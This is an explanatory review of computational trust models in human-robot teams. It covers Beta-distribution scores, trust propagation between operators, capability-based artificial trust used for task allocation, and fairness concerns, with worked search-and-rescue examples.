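People and rovers can count a teammate's successes and failures equally easily, and nobody has to wear a sensor. The simplest score is the share of successes. A rover that has read six tags correctly and misread four scores 0.6. A rover with 60 correct readings and 40 mistakes gets the same score, but the searcher has much better reason to believe the second one.

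A Beta distribution keeps that difference. It is a curve that shows how plausible each value from 0 to 1 is as the teammate's true success rate. The curve's shape depends on α, the total of the trustor's good experience, and β, the total of the bad. Expected trust is the mean of the distribution, α/(α + β).

| | α = 6, β = 4 | α = 60, β = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected trust | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Range that contains the true rate with 95 per cent probability | 0.30 to 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
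| Expected trust after one more failure | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Ten more tags could easily show that the first rover is much better or worse than its score, but they would hardly change the estimate for the second.

A trustor who knows nothing about a teammate often starts with α and β both at 1, which gives a score of 0.5. A teammate with 50 successes and 50 failures also scores about 0.5. If a robot passed on only the score, the recipient could not tell an unknown teammate from one who fails half the time. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human‑AI team trust*, similarly distinguish between distrusting someone and having no settled belief about them.

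Computer scientists developed these scores for online markets, where buyers deal with sellers they have never met. Some markets store one reputation per seller centrally. In others, each buyer keeps private scores, so a newcomer has to ask someone who has dealt with the seller. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Enabling Team of Teams*, cite Jøsang and Ismail's 2002 Beta reputation system as one influence on their own model. They do not think such systems will work unchanged for robots, because people's trust in machines follows its own patterns.

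### How much a failure costs

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a Beta score around three of those patterns. A person's trust depends on what it was a moment earlier, failures usually move it more than successes do, and it settles down over repeated dealings with the same machine. Their rule changes one number after each task:

- after a success, αᵢ = αᵢ₋₁ + wₛ
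- after a failure, βᵢ = βᵢ₋₁ + w_f

The gains wₛ and w_f differ from person to person, and for most people in their data w_f was larger. If the robot succeeds at a constant rate r, trust eventually settles at

r·wₛ ÷ (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f)

Suppose a success adds 20 and a failure adds 50, as in one of Guo and Yang's illustrations. The searcher's trust then settles at 18 ÷ 23, or 0.78, for a rover that is right 90 per cent of the time, and at 12 ÷ 32, or 0.38, for one that is right 60 per cent of the time. She undertrusts both, and more experience will not correct this. The rule is meant to predict the trust a person will report, which may differ from the trust the teammate deserves. For a rover to estimate a teammate fairly, the two gains must be equal, so that the score settles at the teammate's success rate, r.

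Even when successes and failures are weighted equally, a failure lowers trust in a trusted teammate more than a success raises it. After 9 successes and 1 failure, another success raises trust from 0.90 to 0.91, while another failure lowers it to 0.82. After 1 success and 9 failures, a success changes trust more than a failure does. In both cases, the less expected outcome has the larger effect. An experimenter who sees trust drop sharply after a good robot's single error therefore can't conclude from this alone that people weigh failures unfairly.

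Guo and Yang tested their rule on data from 39 people, who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. Each person did 100 trials and rated their trust after every one. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang started the model from the other 38 people's gains, then updated it with that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error fell to 0.059 when the model used every second rating and rose to 0.085 when it used every 25th.

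So the model still needs people to rate their trust, only less often. Guo and Yang compared it only with two other trust models, not with a program that repeats the person's latest rating. That program might also have done well, because most participants' trust levelled off after the early trials.

The rule fit some participants' ratings better than others'. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three groups: those whose trust followed the drones' record, "oscillators" whose trust swung up and down, and "disbelievers" whose trust stayed low. A very small wₛ could reproduce a disbeliever's ratings. But each trial has less effect as the counts grow, so no fixed gains could reproduce an oscillator's swings after a long, steady record.

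### What interventions add

The Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which Xu and Dudek published in 2015, also draws on the person's behaviour. It applies to a robot that works under the supervision of a person who can take control. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues list its inputs as the robot's failures, the person's interventions and performance on the task.

Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, set out its equations. The first predicts trust from performance:

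predicted trust = previous trust + constant + a × performance + b × change in performance

The model allows for some random spread around this prediction, then uses the person's actions to correct it. Suppose that supervisors take over in 10 per cent of trials when their trust is high and 40 per cent when it is low. A takeover then multiplies the odds that trust is low by four. (Obi and colleagues also print Guo and Yang's rule, but with β growing after a success, so a programmer should copy that rule from the original.)

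OPTIMo's estimate can fall when a supervisor intervenes, even if the log contains no failure. She may take over because she has seen the robot heading for a hole that its sensors missed, and a count of successes would not reflect her doubt. But interventions, like delegation, can also have causes unrelated to trust, such as boredom.

On Guo and Yang's data, OPTIMo's error was 0.139, almost twice that of the Beta model. But Guo and Yang ran all three models on the robot's performance alone, so OPTIMo ran without the interventions that distinguish it from the other two. The result is evidence that counting successes and failures predicts trust better than OPTIMo's performance equation on that task. One likely reason is that the equation is linear, so the hundredth failure changes predicted trust as much as the first. The equation can also produce predictions below 0 or above 1, which the program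 has to cut off at those limits.

### When the teammate changes

As the counts grow, each new result changes the score less. This is a disadvantage if the teammate's ability changes, and Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes it stays constant. Suppose a rover has read 95 tags correctly and 5 wrongly in clear air. Smoke then fills the corridor, and the rover reads six of the next ten correctly. Its counts are now 101 and 9, which gives a score of 0.92, though its success rate in smoke is about 0.60.

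One remedy is to shrink both counts before each update. If the trustor keeps 90 per cent of each, the record never amounts to more than about ten trials, and the same ten tags lower the score to about 0.72. However, the score then fluctuates more when nothing has changed. Keeping separate counts for clear air and smoke avoids this, but each record then contains less evidence, and a team member has to recognise when there is smoke.

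Obi and colleagues' own model, Expectation Confirmation Trust, shrinks the trust value itself when there are no dealings with the robot. At 5 per cent a step, trust of 0.6 falls to 0.36 after ten idle steps. Shrinking counts of 60 and 40 to 36 and 24 would instead leave expected trust at 0.6 and widen the range around it. Shrinking the counts seems better for a rover that has merely been out of sight, because a lack of contact should make a trustor less certain of its estimate without lowering it.

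The same model changes trust according to the gap between a robot's performance and what people expected. Excellent work that everyone expected therefore doesn't increase trust in the robot, though it would raise a Beta score.

### Trust at second hand

The searcher may hear about a rover from the coordinator before working with it. Guo and colleagues' trust inference and propagation (TIP) model includes this indirect experience as well as direct experience. It estimates people's trust in robots, so the trustor in its equations is always a person.

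After working with a robot, the trustor updates both counts:

- α = previous α + s × p
- β = previous β + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the session's decisions that the robot got right, and s and f are the person's gains from success and failure. When a teammate reports their own trust in the robot, the trustor updates one count:

- if the report is higher than her own trust, α = previous α + ŝ × c × (report − own trust)
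- if it is lower, β = previous β + f̂ × c × (own trust − report)

The value c is her trust in the teammate, and ŝ and f̂ are her gains from indirect experience.

Suppose the searcher starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and both direct gains are 1. She watches a rover get nine tags out of ten right. Her counts become 6.9 and 4.1, and her trust rises from 0.6 to 6.9 ÷ 11.0, or 0.627. In a later session the coordinator, whom she trusts at 0.8, reports trust of 0.9 in the same rover. With an indirect gain of 2, α rises by 2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.627), or 0.436. Her trust becomes 7.336 ÷ 11.436, or 0.641. If the coordinator had reported 0.3, β would have risen by 0.524 and her trust would have fallen to 0.599.

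Nine correct readings had a small effect because the model treats the whole session as one unit of experience, 0.9 of it good and 0.1 bad. If every tag counted as a unit, the searcher's trust would have risen to 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Larger gains would produce the same increase, but an α of 6 can represent different amounts of evidence in different models.

The coordinator's report also omits how much evidence it is based on, so a 0.9 from one session changes the searcher's trust as much as a 0.9 from a hundred. If the coordinator's trust equaled the searcher's, the counts would not change, although two people who had reached the same view separately would have good reason to be more confident in it. If the coordinator repeated the 0.9, the searcher's trust would rise again, to 0.654, without any new evidence. Sharing counts and their sources would avoid these problems, but people do not usually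 describe a rover in counts, and the model's designers wanted a single number that non-experts could give easily.

Guo and colleagues prove that two people's trust in a robot converges if they take turns working with it, its reliability is constant, and their trust in each other is constant. If one works with the robot and the other only listens to the worker, the listener's trust ends up equal to the worker's. By their equations, this happens as long as the listener trusts the worker at all, though low trust slows the convergence. The listener would also take on any undertrust, without ever having seen the robot fail. With the gains of 20 and 50 used earlier, both people's trust in a 90 per cent reliable rover would end up at 0.78.

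### Thirty people and two drones

To test the model, Guo and colleagues had 30 people work in 15 pairs. Each pair had two simulated drones, a red one that detected threats with 90 per cent accuracy and a blue one with 60 per cent accuracy. In each of 15 sessions, the computer randomly assigned one drone to each person. At each of ten locations, the person had three seconds to decide whether any of four camera views showed a threat.

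After the session, each person saw how many correct choices they and their drone had made, and rated their trust in the drone. Their partner received this rating, but not the drone's results, and then rated the same drone. Finally, each person rated how accurately their partner judged drones.

Average trust rose from 0.57 to 0.83 for the red drone and fell from 0.61 to 0.46 for the blue one. Each ended below that drone's accuracy. If those averages had settled, the long-run formula implies that a failure counted about 1.8 times as much as a success, with nearly the same result for either drone.

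Partners' ratings also converged. The average gap between them started at 0.27 for both drones and ended at 0.06 for the red one and 0.07 for the blue. The final gaps between people in different pairs were 0.11 for the red drone and 0.22 for the blue. If participants had learned only from their own sessions, partners' ratings should have been no closer to each other than to anyone else's.

Trust therefore passed between partners, but the experiment encouraged it. Participants saw their partner's rating on the screen and were asked to take it into account. A bonus of up to $10 depended on the pair's joint accuracy, which gave both people a reason to be honest and to listen. The experiment did not test how far trust would spread without this encouragement between busy people on a bad radio link.

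Guo and colleagues then compared the full model with two reduced versions. The root-mean-square errors were:

| Experience included | Red drone | Blue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect | 0.057 | 0.082 |
| Direct only | 0.085 | 0.107 |
| Indirect only | 0.128 | 0.130 |

Direct experience clearly accounted for most of the model's fit. The benefit of adding indirect experience is harder to judge, because the researchers measured these errors on the same ratings they used to fit each model. For each person and drone, the full model has six adjustable numbers and the direct-only version has four, with only 16 ratings to fit. The full model becomes the direct-only one when both indirect gains are zero, so it could hardly have fitted worse, and some of the improvement is automatic.

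In a fairer test, Guo and colleagues fitted the full model to each person's first nine ratings, including the one from before the first session, and used it to predict the last seven. The errors were 0.052 and 0.077, so the model was not merely reproducing the ratings it was fitted to. But these were the same people, their trust had largely levelled off by then, and there is no matching figure for the direct-only version. *TIP*, the journal version (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2024), again reports 15 pairs. A more convincing test would fit the model to some pairs and predict the ratings of others, much as Guo and Yang did with individuals.

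### Where the chain breaks

The searcher should not necessarily trust a rover just because she trusts the coordinator and the coordinator trusts the rover. She may rely on the coordinator completely to relay messages but still think him a poor judge of cameras. Guo and colleagues therefore asked participants how well their partner judged drones, rather than how much they trusted the partner in general.

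The task can also change at the other end of the chain. If the coordinator has only seen the rover draw maps, his 0.9 is weak evidence of how well it reads tags. Trust in a teammate's integrity may also fail to pass along the chain if the two people hold the teammate to different principles.

Praise from an unreliable source should leave the searcher's trust in the rover roughly unchanged, and under TIP it does. If she trusts the rover at 0.627 and the coordinator at only 0.2, learning that the coordinator trusts the rover at 0.9 would raise her trust to just 0.631. A simpler method is to multiply the scores along the chain. This gives 0.72 if she trusts the coordinator at 0.8, but 0.18 if she trusts the coordinator at 0.2, which amounts to strong distrust of the rover because someone unreliable praised it.

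TIP assumes that people report their trust truthfully, and Guo and colleagues expect slower agreement when someone has a motive to cheat. Relationships may matter even among honest people. Guo and colleagues told participants not to interact with each other before the experiment, so they had little information besides ratings. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) compares how trust in autonomous systems passes between friends and between strangers. The comparison is relevant to emergency teams, which often include both.

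### One bad robot among several

TIP keeps separate counts for each robot, so a mistake by the red drone cannot directly lower anyone's trust in the blue one. It therefore assumes component-level trust, but people do not always behave that way. In a 2010 experiment by Keller and Rice, participants did a simulated flying task while automated aids helped them monitor gauges. Those who had one perfect aid and one unreliable aid treated the perfect one much as they treated the unreliable one, as we would expect if their trust were system-wide.

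Guo and colleagues' participants told their two drones apart. The drones' accuracy differed by 30 percentage points, and final trust in them differed by 37. If people had merged the two, the gap in trust should have been smaller than the gap in accuracy. But the drones were easy to keep separate because they had different colours, each person used one at a time, and the computer reported that drone's score before asking for a rating. Someone watching several gauges while flying gets much less help keeping them separate. The study also had no group with two good drones, so the blue drone may still have slightly lowered trust in the red one.

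A Beta score could represent this spillover by adding part of one robot's failure to the other's failure count. Suppose two rovers each have 6 successes and 4 failures, and 30 per cent of each new failure carries over. When the red rover fails, its score drops to 6 ÷ 11, or 0.55, and the blue rover's drops to 6 ÷ 10.3, or 0.58.

That 30 per cent could be a bias or good sense, depending on what caused the failure. If the red rover misread a tag because of a software fault, and the blue one runs the same software, the searcher should doubt both, but if the red rover had mud on its lens, she should doubt only that one. A belief network could distinguish the two cases with a node for the shared software, though some people may still blame both rovers for the mud.

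### One number for a team

Suppose now that the searcher's scores for three teammates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the coordinator wants a single value for the team. If each score is a fair estimate of the teammate's chance of doing its part, different formulas answer different questions:

| Formula | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | The most that the chance of all three succeeding can be |
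| Mean | 0.70 | The share of the work done well, if they divide it equally |
| Product | 0.29 | The chance that all three succeed, if their failures are independent |
| One minus the product of the failure chances | 0.99 | The chance that at least one succeeds, if their failures are independent |

Hunt and colleagues' hypothesis that the weakest component limits the team corresponds to using the minimum of the members' scores. It holds for jobs that need every member. If one rover has to find the hazard, a second has to relay the message and a person has to act on it, the team cannot succeed more often than its least reliable member. When failures tend to coincide, for example when smoke stops everybody at once, the team's chance of success lies between the product of the members' individual chances and the lowest of them. If any one of the three could do the job alone, the weakest member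 has little effect on the team's chance of success.

The choice of formula also affects which score is most worth raising. Raising the best score from 0.9 to 1.0 and raising the worst from 0.4 to 0.5 both lift the mean to 0.73. Only the second change raises the minimum, and it lifts the product to 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the first. The product falls as a team grows. Ten teammates who each score 0.9 have a product of 0.35, which is correct if all ten must succeed but misleading if the extra members are spares.

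None of these formulas takes account of who depends on whom. The teammate at 0.4 matters far more to the mission if it is the only radio relay between the building and the coordinator than if it is a spare rover in an empty wing. A network measure could weight each score by the number of tasks or messages that pass through that member. *Metrics for Human-Robot Team Design* (2022) similarly argues for looking beyond results. In a spacecraft maintenance example, its five measures of teamwork picked up features of human-robot interaction that performance and efficiency measures did not. They are not trust scores, but they could help decide which trust scores to weight most heavily.

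Obi and colleagues define team trust in a robot as the mean of the human members' trust in it, whereas the table combines one person's trust in three teammates. If three people trust a rover at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the mean of 0.7 hides that one of them will probably refuse to follow the rover.

Organisational psychologists define team trust as a belief that the members share, as Tielman and colleagues explain, and some researchers treat it as a state of the whole team that emerges and changes over time. Studies of human-AI teams often look at individual beliefs instead. Under the psychologists' definition, three people with trust scores of 0.7 have a shared belief that three people with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 lack, though both groups average 0.7. The gap between partners' ratings, which Guo and colleagues tracked, comes closer to measuring shared trust than any average does.

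### Larger teams, so far in simulation

A team of ten people and ten robots has 380 trust relationships, 100 of which are a person's trust in a robot. Obi and colleagues simulated search teams of two, five and ten people with equal numbers of robots, and used several trust models to help allocate tasks. Allocation with trust models generally gave better results in the largest team than in the smaller ones, and no model was always the best. But the terrain they describe also changed with team size, from flat ground for the small team to rough ground for the medium one and dense obstacles for the large one. The obstacles, rather than the team's size, may therefore explain why trust was more useful in the large team.

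In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated teams of 2 to 10 members under various conditions. The scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust, 73.2 out of 100, but the lowest task success, 33.4 per cent. The trust-recovery scenario had the lowest trust, 38.2, and the highest productivity. A Beta score with equal gains would not normally rise for a robot that kept failing. In Kalluri's simulation, transparency and communication can repair trust after a failure, which may be why trust in the unreliable robot stayed so high.

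No people took part, so the result is a warning about what such a model can produce, not evidence of how teams behave. Kalluri compared the simulation with a large review of experiments. The simulation reproduced how strongly four of the eight factors were linked to trust, and did better at ranking the factors from strongest to weakest. The review had found that failures affect trust about 1.5 times as strongly as successes, but over whole simulated missions the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.55.

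Kalluri concludes that teams should track both the level of trust and the gap between trust and capability. The gap has to be measured for each member before it is averaged. Suppose the searcher trusts three teammates at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and they succeed at rates of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. Mean trust and mean success are both 0.7, so her trust looks perfectly calibrated, although she relies too much on the first teammate and too little on the third. The average size of the individual gaps is 0.2, which at least shows that her trust is miscalibrated.

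## How robots score their human teammates

A robot that can predict how far people trust it still has to decide how far to rely on them. Without its own estimate of how far to trust each person, it can only trust everyone or check everything. Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020), in *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a person and a robot arm taking apart an electric car battery. The person positions the battery and the arm loosens the screws. If the person puts the battery in the wrong way round, an arm that trusts people unconditionally may drive its screwdriver into the battery's modules. Checking every human action would avoid this but slow the work down. With an estimate of its trust in the person, the arm could reduce its force or speed only when trust is low. This is a proposal, and the experiment, with a simulated arm in mixed reality, was still being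 planned.

A robot may also have to choose between people. In the Delft University of Technology dissertation *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) imagines a small robot that finds a victim in rubble and needs a human rescuer. A single overall score for each rescuer would not be enough to pick one, because the robot would have to estimate who is strong enough to carry the victim, who can do it quickly and who is motivated to go to that spot.

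### Matching a person to a task

The capability-matching model that Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* starts from the task. Each task requires a certain level of each of several capabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot doesn't know the person's level, so for each capability it keeps a range with a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u, and treats every level in between as equally likely. For a stranger, the range is 0 to 1. If a task requires a level r that lies between the limits, the chance that the person meets the requirement is:

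ψ = (u − r) ÷ (u − ℓ)

ψ is 1 if r is at or below the lower limit and 0 if r is at or above the upper limit. The robot's trust in the person for that task is the product of the ψ values for all the capabilities.

Suppose a rover finds a casualty at the top of a collapsed staircase. Reaching and treating the casualty requires 0.6 in both climbing and first aid. The rover puts the searcher's climbing between 0.4 and 0.8, so ψ is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. It puts her first aid between 0.5 and 1.0, so ψ is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Its trust in her for this task is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40.

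After a success, the rover raises each lower limit to the level that the task required. After a failure, it lowers each upper limit to that level. (If the result contradicts the range, for example when she succeeds at something above her upper limit, the range widens instead.)

| | Climbing | First aid | Trust for this task | Trust for a task requiring 0.7 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
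| After a success | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| After a failure | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As the last column shows, the rover can estimate its trust in the searcher for a task she has never done, because one task provides evidence about another. This is the main advantage over counting successes and failures. Easy successes also can't inflate a score much. If a stranger succeeds at a task requiring 0.2 in climbing, the rover's trust in them for a climb requiring 0.6 rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and repeating the easy climb a hundred times would not raise it further.

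The table also shows that a single result abruptly moves trust for the same task from 0.40 to either 0 or 1. If the searcher fails at the task once and then succeeds once, both ranges shrink to the single point 0.6, where the published formula gives ψ as both 1 and 0. For robots with a longer record, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues instead suggest choosing the limits that best fit the person's success rates across all the tasks observed. This is slower to compute but much more sensible.

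Trust also depends on how finely the designers divide up people's abilities. If a task requires 0.6 in climbing and 0.6 in first aid, the robot's trust in a stranger is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If the designers had instead listed one capability called "rescue", also at 0.6, trust would be 0.40. The designers also use judgement to set the required levels. If a climb rated 0.6 is really a 0.8, a failure will lower the robot's trust in the searcher more than it should.

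Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested the model on 284 people, but these people were the trustors. Each rated how much sensing and processing four driving tasks required of an automated vehicle, watched videos of the vehicle succeeding or failing at three of them, and rated their trust in it for the fourth. For human trustors, the model replaces the sharp limits with a smoother curve. Its average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 for a model that judged the similarity of tasks from their descriptions and 0.280 for one similar to OPTIMo. Some of the improvement may come from the participants' ratings of the tasks, which the description-based model did not use.

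The researchers tested a robot's trust in others only in simulation, with invented tasks and a trustee whose two unnamed capabilities never changed. They say these could include honesty, benevolence or integrity. That seems doubtful, because the model assumes that anyone who manages a hard task will probably manage an easier one, and a searcher who would carry a casualty through smoke may still skip a dull equipment check.

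### Sharing out the tasks

Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues used these estimates to decide who does what. In *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (2022), the robot calculates an expected profit for each member and gives the task to whoever has the highest:

expected profit = trust × reward for success − cost of using that member

The full formula also has a penalty for failure, which Ali and colleagues set to zero in their simulation. They warn against doing this where people could get hurt.

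The simulation had one human and one robot. The human's true levels on two unnamed capabilities were 0.55 and 0.75, and the robot's, which it knew, were 0.70 and 0.40. For every task, using the human cost two thirds of the reward and using the robot cost a quarter. The human therefore got a task only if the robot's trust in the human exceeded its trust in itself by more than 5/12, or about 0.42.

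This margin matters most at the start, when the human is a stranger to the robot. Suppose a task requires 0.3 of the first capability and 0.5 of the second. The human can do it easily, but the robot can't because it falls short on the second capability. The robot's initial trust in the human is only 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, so it keeps the task and almost certainly fails. As the human does other tasks, the ranges narrow and the allocation improves.

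The researchers ran the simulation ten times with 500 tasks each. They compared their method with random allocation and with an existing method by Tsarouchi and colleagues, which gives each task to a capable member at the lowest cost and discards tasks that nobody can do. These are the median results:

| | Tasks completed | Human's success rate | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human's levels known** | | | |
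| Trust-based | 80% | 96% | 47% |
| Tsarouchi and colleagues | 79% | 72% | 38% |
| Random | 66% | 74% | 10% |
| **Human's levels not known** | | | |
| Trust-based, learning from scratch | 77% | 95% | 41% |
| Tsarouchi and colleagues, overrating the human by 0.1 | 79% | 67% | 38% |

The trust-based method earned more reward than the existing one but did not complete more tasks. When it had to learn the human's levels, it completed significantly fewer. Part of its lead in reward comes from how the researchers scored discarded tasks. They counted each one as a failure, assigned it at random to the human or the robot, and counted that member's cost, although nobody had attempted the task. A real team that turned down an impossible task would not usually incur that cost.

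The success rates don't show which teammate is more capable either. The human's 96 per cent is higher than the robot's 74 per cent mainly because the robot was cheaper and so received most of the tasks that neither could do. A supervisor who compared the two by these rates would underrate the robot, or the human if the costs were reversed.

The robot learned fairly quickly. Ali and colleagues measured its error by adding up the distances of the two limits from the human's true level, which gives a total of 1 for each capability at the start. The median error fell to 0.25 for both capabilities after the human had done ten tasks, and to 0.14 and 0.13 after twenty. But the Bristol search had only ten codes in all, so a short mission with strangers might end before the robot had learned much.

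No people took part in this simulation. Physical robots have also used trust models. *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2025) describes an assembly robot that combines a model of robot-human trust with a planner that uses trust to choose how the robot hands over objects. Alhaji and colleagues criticise some earlier models for assembly work for ignoring the differences between the two partners by applying the same formula to the person's trust and the robot's.

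### A bad start

Ali and colleagues point out that if a person fails early on at a task well within their ability, the robot's range can settle below the person's true level. The robot then gives such tasks to someone else, so it never sees the successes that would correct the mistake. In the staircase example, one failure reduces the rover's trust in the searcher to zero for that climb and for anything harder, even if she failed only because the coordinator had called her away.

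Their simulation hardly tested this problem because flukes were rare. A simulated human whose level was 0.1 above the requirement on both capabilities succeeded about 99 per cent of the time. Real people fail more often than that because they get tired, interrupted or unlucky. Someone who succeeds at a task 80 per cent of the time will fail at least two of their first three attempts about one time in ten. A robot that judged people on three attempts would probably misjudge somebody in a large team.

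Vinanzi and colleagues give the example of a service robot helping someone set a table. If the person often drops dishes, the robot might offer to carry them and suggest that the person fetch the cutlery. The offer is considerate, and a mistaken judgment does little harm. But if the person dropped the dishes only because they were wet that evening, the robot will keep underestimating the person unless it lets them try again.

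The simplest remedy is for the robot to occasionally hand over a task despite its low trust, when failure would do little harm. Logging interruptions would also help. So would logging each part of a task separately, because a single "failure" does not show which capability fell short. If the searcher reached the casualty but could not stop the bleeding, the published rule would lower both her climbing range and her first-aid range, although her climbing range should go up.

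To account for tiredness, Ali and colleagues plan to scale a person's capabilities by their current capacity. At 80 per cent capacity, a capability level of 0.75 would count as 0.60 until the person had rested. This is much fairer than recording a permanent loss of ability, but the robot would need to know how tired the person is. In most teams, asking the person would be easier than inferring tiredness from their pulse.

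### Able, willing, or neither

People also leave tasks undone because they don't want to do them. The Delft researchers therefore separate competence (can my teammate do this?) from willingness (will my teammate do it?). *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) adds external factors, such as whether the teammate has the opportunity and permission. A team's designers use a table to assess all three for each task and role. Role matters because a person may be happy to carry a light object alone but not with a robot's help, and may want that help with a heavy one. The researchers evaluated the table in two paired interviews and a five-person focus group about a search-and-rescue scenario, so there is no evidence yet of how well a robot would perform with it.

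A robot can't observe a teammate's competence or willingness directly, so it has to infer them from signs. Speed and past results are signs of competence. For willingness, *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) points to people's preferences among tasks, but adds that people also choose a task because it is close by or because they have seen it before. If the searcher walks past a tag, she may dislike scanning, or she may have a more efficient route in mind.

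A robot cannot distinguish willingness from competence by results alone. Suppose one person is willing to do 50 of 100 tasks and succeeds at 90 per cent of them, while another is willing to do 90 and succeeds at half. Both complete 45. The first might prefer different work and the second might want help, but a robot that counted only completed tasks would treat them alike. A log of attempts would show 50 for the first person and 90 for the second. Even then, a person may decline a task because they expect to fail, so what looks like unwillingness may be a judgement about their own competence. Centeio Jorge suggests that robots ask people directly about both.

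A robot's score for a teammate also depends on how it combines its beliefs about them. *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) defines a robot's trust as its belief about the person's trustworthiness, and gives the example of a weighted sum of beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity. With equal weights, someone with no ability but perfect benevolence and integrity would score 0.67 out of 1. The weights can vary with the task, and for lifting a heavy rock, nearly all the weight should go on ability. Where a task needs both competence and willingness, multiplying the two is safer, because a zero on either gives a score of zero.

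The same paper argues that the robot's trust in a person partly depends on the person's trust in the robot. In its example, either the car drives itself or a person drives it by following its instructions. A driver who trusts the car is more likely to follow an instruction not to change lanes, so the car can rely on that driver more. Alhaji and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for the battery task. A worker who trusts the arm too much may expect it to deal safely with rusty screws and fail to step in, so the arm should trust that worker less. Both arguments are sound for their own tasks, because trust in the robot makes people more reliable at following its instructions but less reliable at catching its mistakes. A network that estimates the robot's trust in others therefore has to account for which of these the task requires.

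### Willingness in simulated missions

In the first Delft experiment, 54 people played an online game set in a supermarket, where they helped two artificial agents collect items. The researchers varied the participants' ability, benevolence and integrity across four conditions and looked for signs of each in their behaviour. Signs of all three had some influence on how trustworthy a participant was, but the main influences were the participant's strategy for the game and the benefits and drawbacks of each task. A robot that took every refusal to help as a lack of benevolence would therefore often be wrong. Because of this result, Centeio Jorge replaced ability, benevolence and integrity with competence and willingness as the basis for a robot's decisions.

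The 2024 paper with de Visser describes the design of a proposed study but no results. A person and a robot would clear obstacles and bring victims to a safe zone in two simulated search and rescue missions of about ten minutes each. In one condition, the robot would ignore the person's preferences. In another, it would take the tasks the person liked least and leave the favourites to the person. In a third, it would do the same but also explain the plan before starting.

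In an experiment from Centeio Jorge's 2026 dissertation, each participant worked with two virtual robots in a search and rescue game. One robot divided the tasks according to the participant's stated willingness, and the other divided them equally by effort. Participants wanted a robot to consider their preferences when the task was not critical, but in urgent work they prioritized efficiency and their own involvement. Only some participants could change the plan, and they seemed more engaged and took more initiative than the others.

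A robot must still consider willingness in an emergency. Willingness can mean a preference that the robot should respect, or a forecast of whether the person will do the task. The experiment suggests that people are ready to set their preferences aside when lives are at stake. But the robot still needs the forecast, and a stated preference may not predict what the person will do. A searcher who rates carrying casualties as her least favourite job may never refuse it. The game also put nobody in danger, so it can't show how willingness changes when a person is frightened.

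### Whether a machine's estimate is trust

Centeio Jorge reports that some researchers strongly object to calling any of this trust. They hold that trust is a human matter nobody can truly model, and that developers should talk about expectation or reliability instead. The objection has some force against the work of Ali and colleagues, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. The number their robot computes is a probability of success based on capability alone, so "expected success" would describe it just as well.

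The usual reply is functionalist, in line with Lewis and Marsh's view of trust. Centeio Jorge and colleagues treat trust as a relation between a trustor, a trustee and a task. A robot's estimate can then count as trust if it determines whether the robot hands over a task, checks the work or offers help, in situations where a wrong choice has bad consequences. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues claim even less by using the term "artificial trust", which separates the robot's estimate from natural trust and leaves open how alike they are.

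The reply is good enough for designing a robot, and "reliability" would be too narrow for an estimate that includes willingness or integrity. The word "trust" matters more when the robot's teammates hear it, because "the robot doesn't trust you" sounds like a judgement of their character. Saying that the robot gives this climb a 40 per cent chance of success offers them a forecast they can dispute.

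### Fairness to the people scored

People care a good deal about how others judge their trustworthiness. Centeio Jorge notes that they have reason to, because someone labeled "untrustworthy" can lose a job or a loan. A low score can also be self-fulfilling, because a person who believes the robot doesn't trust them is likely to cooperate less, which the robot then records. Experimenters have begun to test whether showing people their scores helps.

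Alhaji and colleagues stress that they do not want their robot to judge people's behaviour and performance, only to allow for unwanted errors. But a fire service that keeps the scores after a mission could still use them to decide on promotions, and a score good enough to make a robot arm slow down may be far too crude for that. Keeping scores separate for each task and deleting them after the mission would reduce the risk, but the robot would then have to start again with people it has worked with before.

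Vinanzi and colleagues also mention security robots in shops, which could use trust estimates to pick out suspicious behaviour. Unlike a teammate, who can argue with the robot, a shopper has not agreed to work with it, doesn't know that a score exists and has no supervisor to complain to. A mistake that would only mean fetching cutlery at home could lead to a confrontation with a guard in a shop.

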